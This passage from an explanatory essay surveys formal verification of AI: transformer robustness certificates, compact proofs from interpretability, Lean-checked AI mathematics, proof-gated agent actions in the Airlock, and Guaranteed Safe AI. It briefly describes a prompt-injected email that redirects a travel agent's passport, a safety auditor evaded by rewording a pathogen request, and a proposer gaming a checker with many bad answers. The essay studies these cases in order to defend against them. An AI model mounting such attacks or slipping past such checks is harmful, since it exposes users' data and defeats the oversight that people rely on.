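Only the first row of the table reports a strict proof. For later layers and for outputs, Zhang and colleagues estimate the error of the linear approximation from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call all their results sound, and they found no counterexample in 450 trials, but the largest error in a sample can be smaller than the true maximum. They also give a formula for a guaranteed limit on the error. On a small four-layer test model, this limit was at least 75 times the sampled estimate before the safety factor, so few of the certificates would be likely to hold if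 the limit were used instead.

The sets are also very small. According to Zhang and colleagues, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest sentence with one token replaced. The set around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence, so the certificate does not cover even one typing error.

Proofs of this kind can still help check claims about how a model works. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts with a repeated name, using ε = 0.0005. They could certify the behaviour of head 0.10 on all 60 prompts, but that of head 0.1 on only one. Even on the unaltered prompts, head 0.1 attended to the expected word in only 36 of the 60.

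Other proofs concern the implementation. George and colleagues define attention in Lean as a mathematical operation and prove that faster, block-by-block versions of it compute the same function in exact arithmetic.

### Candidates for a specification

Small balls around embeddings contain no other text, so a more natural choice is the set of sentences with the same meaning. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, collect the synonyms of each word, take the smallest convex set around their embeddings, and allow every combination. This covers a huge number of sentences without listing them, but it also includes many points that correspond to no sentence. The safeNLP benchmark similarly uses a box around variants of a sentence.

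But a property about synonyms may be false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. No verifier can prove that the prediction is stable for those sentences, however tight its bounds. It's also not obvious that the prediction should be stable, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing and often call for different next words.

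A specification can also limit probabilities, for example by requiring that a given token never gets a probability above 1% after any text in X. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), which aims at fairness certificates, uses the general form of this check, enclosing the possible outputs in a zonotope and confirming that the zonotope does not overlap an unsafe set. These properties are precise, but they cover only the choice of one token. The network runs 100 times to write an answer of 100 tokens, each time reading the tokens chosen so far, so a proof about whole answers has to deal with this feedback loop.

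A finite list of prompts is the easiest set to define. Andric's BlockCert only measures errors on such a list, but Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proves something about one. The task is to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double, and the list has 1,280 prompts. Somani considers a circuit, a small part of a network that performs one task, and proves four properties of it:

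- It chooses the same mark as a short reference program on every prompt.
- Changes to the prompt that are irrelevant to the task do not affect the choice.
- Each of the circuit's three connections is needed for 640 of the prompts.
- The choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each number entering the final step.

Running the circuit on all the prompts would establish the first property. The last property covers infinitely many changes but is easy to prove because the final step is linear. If u and w are the lists of weights for the right and the wrong mark, a change of up to ε in each number reduces the right mark's lead by at most ε times the sum of |u_i − w_i|. The largest safe ε depends on the prompt, and its smallest value was 0.01515.

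The verified circuit comes from a GPT-2-sized model that Somani rebuilt for verification. Somani replaced softmax with a piecewise-linear substitute, removed the normalisation steps after training, and replaced the circuit's attention head with a short program. Removing the normalisation raised the model's loss by only 0.0087. The specification compares only the scores of the two quotation marks, so a circuit can satisfy it while scoring some third token higher than both.

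None of these candidates comes close to "never gives harmful advice". To write that as a specification, someone would have to define the set Y of acceptable answers, but whether an answer is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do with it. The same dosing instructions can help one patient and kill another, and people disagree about many other cases even when they know all the facts.

A second network could score answers for harm, and a formal specification could require a low score. But the proof would cover only what the scorer measures, and the scorer may itself have adversarial examples. Ladner and Althoff describe a similar failure with an auditor who reads a model's internal features. The auditor blocks a request about cultivating a pathogen because the most active features concern pathogens, but allows it after a small change of wording makes features about workplace culture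 the most active.

*Vertex-Softmax* notes that guarantees for large language models mostly cover things like a filter around the model, a distribution of prompts or a record of actions, rather than the network's worst-case behavior.

### What no algorithm can decide

If the length of the text is limited, an algorithm can in principle decide any checkable property of a transformer's answers by trying every input. This is impractical even for short texts, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. For continuous input sets, the problem is at least as hard as for ReLU networks, and therefore NP-hard, because a transformer without normalisation whose attention layers always output 0 is a ReLU network.

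Without a limit on length, the question can become undecidable. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites a paper by Jiang, Hahn and colleagues whose title states that softmax transformers are Turing-complete, which means that they can carry out any computation a program can if they have unlimited room for intermediate steps. An algorithm that could tell for every such transformer whether it ever produces a certain token could also tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Real models have limited memory, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but checking them by enumeration is still impractical.

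*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proves that transformers of the kind used to generate text are equivalent to a certain kind of recurrent network, which reads one token at a time. To make the analysis easier, it then approximates the recurrent network by a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and numbers on its transitions. The formal guarantees apply to a restricted architecture, and a result about the automaton holds for the transformer only up to the approximation error.

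### Turning an explanation into a proof

All the verifiers described so far treat the weights as arbitrary numbers. Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained networks compute their answers, and that knowledge might reduce the number of cases a verifier has to check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on a network small enough to check exhaustively in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

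Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of a transformer, from different random starting points, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformer has one attention head, 32 numbers per embedding and no ReLU layers. The copies had an average accuracy of 99.92%. The researchers' theorems give a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument, written once, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy for any network of this design. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy and the longest proof. A program that always returns 0 gives a very short proof, but it shows only that the accuracy is at least 0.

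In these networks, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, so the largest usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies what it attends to. The order of the inputs hardly matters.

The first shortcut uses the structure of attention. Leaving aside the small effects of order, the network scores the right answer above a given wrong one exactly when a sum with one term per input number has the right sign. For the input (50, 20, 30, 40), whose last number supplies the query, the sum is the average of the sums for (50, 20, 20, 40) and (50, 30, 30, 40). If the network gets both of those right, it also gets the original right. The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst-case effect of order. With v possible numbers, the work grows as v³, so Gross and colleagues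 call this the cubic proof.

Sub-cubic proofs avoid looping over every combination of three numbers. They group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case in the group each time, which weakens the bound only slightly if those numbers get hardly any attention. Some also simplify the 64 × 64 table of attention scores. One pattern in the table, in which the score rises with the size of the number attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a proof can calculate with that pattern and bound the rest.

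| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without separating averages | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

"Unexplained dimensions" counts the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes. The fourth row leaves out one algebraic step. To avoid looping over x, y and z together when minimising f(x, y) + g(y, z), a program can minimise f and g separately, but it may then use a different y in each. Moving the average of g over z into the first part removes most of this error if g varies little with z. That step alone doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

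### Small errors that nobody can explain

The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Simplifying the finished table causes little error. It would save more work to simplify each matrix separately, but then the error bound that can be proved is orders of magnitude too large. The actual errors remain small because they mostly cancel, but unless that cancellation can be proved, the bound has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way.

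Suppose 32 errors of size 0.1 have random signs. Their sum is typically about 0.57, but the worst case is 3.2, which is 5.7 times as large. If this gap occurs in each of three successive matrix multiplications, the worst case becomes about 180 times the typical value. Products of Lipschitz constants for deep networks are too large for a similar reason.

One proof in the study shows that this can ruin a result. It simplified the direct path, by which the last number affects the output without going through attention. The guaranteed accuracy was 63.3% with a careful bound on the remainder, but about 0.0003% with a standard matrix decomposition alone.

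Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a better description of a network's main mechanism would not solve the problem, because the difficulty lies in what the description leaves out.

### Does understanding give shorter proofs?

In this experiment, the cubic proof took about four million times fewer operations than running every input and lost less than five percentage points. Proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained were generally shorter. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a proof with fewer free numbers to consider usually needs less calculation anyway.

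A better test compares proofs of the same length. Among proofs that reduce the attention scores to one pattern, the guaranteed accuracy was higher for networks in which that pattern was more dominant. In the clearest case, differences in dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy. So a more accurate explanation gave a better bound, at least for this kind of network.

The sub-cubic proof takes a sixteenth of the computation of the cubic proof, but its bound is 25 percentage points weaker, so it is not worthwhile with only 64 possible numbers. For GPT-2's vocabulary size v, v³ is about 10^14 and v² about 2.5 billion, so the reduction in computation would matter far more, but nobody has shown that the bounds would remain useful at that size. Gross and colleagues' networks also lack the ReLU layers and normalisation of real language models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025)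 lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and recommends the method mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should yield a tight bound from a short calculation.

For GPT-2, the available explanations are much less exact. Researchers usually derive them from a sparse replacement network, which imitates part of the model using features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff bounded the difference between GPT-2's layers and two kinds of replacement, and found it substantial in every layer and larger in later ones. Attacks found real differences that grew in the same way, so loose bounds did not cause this pattern. Retraining one replacement with a verifier's bounds in the loss cut the proven bound on the difference by about 90%. Even then, the proof covered only two or three of the 20 strongest features, guaranteeing that they would stay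 among the strongest when the wording changed.

These limits hold one layer at a time, for sets built around sampled values. Ladner and Althoff report that the sets are still too small for the series rule to join them into a proof about the whole model, and that at layer 6 they are too small by a factor of five.

Somani's results also suggest that a task with a simple explanation need not have a simple mechanism in the model. Choosing the right closing bracket calls for the same procedure as choosing the right quotation mark, but the circuit for brackets was exact only when it included all 144 of the model's attention heads. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, Somani replaced attention heads with programs and retrained the rest. The model regained its accuracy by bypassing the programs.

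Nobody yet has a complete account of how a large language model computes its answers. This matters more for proofs than for most other uses of interpretability. A partial explanation can help an engineer find a fault, but a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever remains unexplained, which in a large model is most of the network. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. Such an estimate might be accurate for large models, but it would not be a guarantee.

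## Checking each output instead of the network

Researchers can prove very few properties that hold for every output of a large language model. For some tasks, though, a program can check each answer instead, so nobody has to prove anything about the model. The model produces an answer along with evidence that it is correct, and the user accepts the answer only if a trusted checker confirms the evidence.

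### A sorted list and a factorisation

Suppose an untrusted program has to sort the list (7, 3, 9, 3). It returns (3, 3, 7, 9) and a second list, (2, 4, 1, 3), which gives the place in the input that each number came from. The checker confirms that:

1. the second list contains each of the places 1 to 4 exactly once
2. each number in the answer equals the input number at the place listed for it
3. no number in the answer is larger than the one after it

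Together these facts imply that the answer is the input in ascending order. A checker that tested only the order would also accept (0, 0, 0, 0).

Checking a factorisation can be far easier than finding one. One multiplication confirms that 8,633 = 89 × 97, but finding the two factors requires a search, and for some numbers with hundreds of digits no known method on ordinary computers finishes in a reasonable time. However, the multiplication confirms only that the given factors are correct. A program that looks for factors and finds none has not shown that the number is prime.

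The argument that accepted answers are correct assumes nothing about the proposer. Let R(x, y) mean that y is an acceptable answer to question x. If the checker accepts only when R(x, y) holds, every accepted answer satisfies R, even if it came from a faulty network or from someone trying to cheat. But the proposer may never produce an answer that passes. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 10%, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of an accepted answer, but more attempts do not help if the proposer is unable to solve the problem.

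Repeated attempts also make the checker more likely to accept a bad answer. If it wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand, a proposer that submits 1,000 different bad answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. And when several answers are acceptable, even a perfect checker leaves the choice among them to the proposer, which may choose one that benefits its maker.

### Mathematics checked in Lean

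The largest current examples are in mathematics, where a theorem prover such as Lean checks the proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists formalised results, including the four-colour theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and a recent result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. It fully formulated its results in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

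A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. Retraction Watch reports that they contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000. The model therefore made no reported progress on roughly nine problems in ten.

About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. We would expect this if the checking works, but three papers are too few to measure how much it helps.

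Lean code attached to a paper may also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quotes a count from the Xena post that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only an intermediate result, Corollary 5.4.

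Xena also discusses whether an AI could exploit a bug in Lean, which has had at least one soundness bug. The post concludes that Lean code is an important signal, but users should run some tests on AI-written code before relying on it. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet run such tests systematically.

### Programs that come with proofs

AI models have begun to write verified software too. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input. He adds that people had not expected this to be possible yet. We can't tell from a single success, though, how often such attempts work.

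The meaning of "correct" depends on the theorem being proved. For a compressor, an obvious theorem is that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that copies files without shrinking them also satisfies this theorem, so the proof doesn't show that a compressor makes files smaller.

*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* suggests that AI agents that do not trust each other could trade programs in this way, extending Necula's scheme. The buyer might ask for proof that a program computes the right function, that it touches only its own memory, or that its timing does not reveal secrets. Running the program in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach, cannot establish that it computes the right function and usually does not prevent its timing from revealing secrets. A sandbox can also often only halt a misbehaving program, whereas a proof rules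 out the misbehaviour in advance.

### Proofs for actions

An agent that sends money or documents can do harm before anyone inspects the result, so the check has to come before the action. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose running the agent in a sandbox called the Airlock, where it can act only through a fixed list of tools. The Airlock runs a tool call only if it comes with a valid proof that the call follows the agreed rules.

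In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip and a visa for a family. The contract limits spending commitments to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. An AI model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and both sides agree in advance to accept its ratings.

Let C(s) mean that state s obeys the rules. Each tool comes with a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that calling the tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′, either during the call or at its end. The agent sees only part of the state, its view v. To make the call, it must prove that for every state s of the running contract that matches v and satisfies C,

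D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds for every such s′.

The first half prevents a vacuous proof. If the model allowed no outcome, the second half would be true of any call, just as every network satisfies a specification with contradictory input bounds.

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and tries to book another night for up to 1,200. The total could reach 2,100, so the statement is false and no proof exists. If the agent obeys an email telling it to send the passport to another address, that call fails for the same kind of reason. The Airlock can reject the call without identifying the email as an attack or determining why the agent obeyed it.

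The situation may change while the agent looks for a proof. The Airlock therefore keeps running a control step that holds the contract within its rules, or ends the contract if necessary. The agent's proof must remain valid after a stated number of these steps. If more have passed, the Airlock does not run the call.

### What the contract's proof covers

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the rules hold at every moment from the start of the contract to its end, whatever the agent requests. The argument is an induction over calls and control steps, and it assumes that:

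- the proof checker is sound
- each tool's model includes everything that can happen during a call
- the control step starts the contract in a state that obeys the rules and keeps it in such states
- the Airlock runs as specified

This theorem is about the recorded state. To extend it to the world, they also assume that the records describe the world correctly, that the rules are enough to give people the protection they want, and that the agent can act only through the Airlock. For example, a record of payment limits keeps real spending within the budget only if the payment company respects those limits.

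The theorem does not guarantee that the trip gets booked, since an agent that never finds a valid proof breaks no rule. The contract may also omit something important. If it required a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent could satisfy it with a useless trip. The hotel ratings still come from an AI model that a cleverly written description might influence, so a hotel may be bad even when the proof correctly shows that its recorded rating is at least 7.

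### Combining tools

Engineers would rather not repeat this work for every contract. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore package tools into modules, such as one for payments and one for bookings. For each module, someone proves once that its models cover everything its tools can do and that its records stay accurate. A theorem then gives the same two guarantees for the combination, under these conditions:

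- The modules describe separate parts of the world and keep separate records.
- Each tool in the contract, including the control step, runs one tool from every module side by side. A module with nothing to do runs an "idle" tool, whose model describes what can happen while it waits.
- Running the tools together causes no change in any module's part that the module's own tool could not have caused or allowed for by itself.

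The third condition rules out interference. While the agent books a hotel, a shop may charge the card for an earlier purchase. That is harmless if the payment module's idle tool allows for such charges. But if the booking tool could issue new payment instructions, the payment module's proof would no longer apply, because it assumes that only the module's own tool can issue them. Separate records are not enough, so someone also has to check the real effects of each combination. This is the contract rule for parts that share an environment, applied to tools.

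The theorem does not show that the rules protect what people care about, since that may involve several modules at once. If two payment companies share one budget B, for instance, the contract must limit the sum of their recorded commitments to B. The control step also needs its own proof that it keeps the combined system within the rules.

Ciliberto and colleagues formalised the framework in Lean, but they leave practical evaluation to future work. Nobody has yet measured whether agents can find these proofs in time, or how often people write contracts that match their intentions. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract.

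### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version of this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), for AI systems that act in the physical world and in society. The proposal has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what people are uncertain about.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It might, for example, limit how much more likely a harmful outcome becomes than if the system did nothing.
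3. A verifier provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

If the proof is valid, the system is acceptable in the model. For it to be safe in reality, the model must also cover every relevant event that can happen, and the specification must exclude every harm people would consider unacceptable. If the proof is about individual outputs, the system must have no way to act except through those outputs. These same assumptions connect the Airlock's records to the world, but they are much harder to satisfy for a power grid or a hospital than for a travel budget.

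### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been pursuing this proposal since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme first directed by Dalrymple. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would let other systems act only with mathematical guarantees, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

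ARIA has since changed much of that plan. The programme cancelled its machine learning branch, and ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for writing and checking proofs. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected, so many of the abilities the branch was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway.

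ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus. ARIA explains in *Safeguarded AI* that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in the May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper system has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

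In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invited teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to do much of the work. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack what they build. The programme is due to end in late 2027. An earlier round offered such teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of that round, so there are no results to judge.

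ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active theory teams under Alessandro Abate, who works on neural proofs for controllers, and under Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, who study logics for verified machine learning.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and compares what some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

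Supporters can reply that an over-approximation is enough, so the model does not have to be complete. The proof about the car in a crosswind needed only a limit on how fast the wind changes. However, this works only if the approximation still leaves some useful action that is provably safe. A model that allowed for every unknown effect of a new drug would include serious harm, so the verifier would have to reject every new drug. The same applies to a message whose effect depends on how a person reacts to it. In these cases Dickson's objection seems right, at least with present science.

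Many harms also have no definition that could go in a specification. Supporters can reply that a narrower rule is sometimes enough. For example, a rule can require that a passport goes only to the consulate without defining privacy. Where no rule will do, the parties can appoint an expert, as in the travel contract, and Ammann wants research on how the people affected can agree on acceptable risks. These replies work for specific duties, but they don't provide a specification for "does no harm", and a capable system may find harmful actions that the narrow rules allow.

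Another objection is that a proof concerns a model and not the world. Ciliberto and colleagues accept this, and their answer is to list every assumption, with the evidence for it and the party responsible. Software can also compare the world with the model during operation. Zheng and colleagues recommend a monitor that hands control to a simpler, verified controller when something looks wrong. This helps only if the monitor measures the right quantity and there is still time to act. HACMS, an American military research programme, provides practical evidence that proofs about software can carry over to the world. Verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

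The effort of writing proofs used to be a strong objection, because it grew quickly with the size of the system. The zlib conversion and OpenAI's mathematics suggest that AI is removing much of this effort. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become remarkably good at formal proof, but warn that rushing to formalise everything could do lasting damage. People still have to read the specifications and assumptions, and will have more of them to read as AI produces more proofs.

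Supporters have the better case for software, payments and communication protocols, where people designed the rules and can write them down. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but argues that this cannot replace work on AI safety or compete with generally capable AI. Critics have the better case for systems whose effects depend on human bodies or minds, because writing proofs faster does not provide the model or specification that those systems lack.
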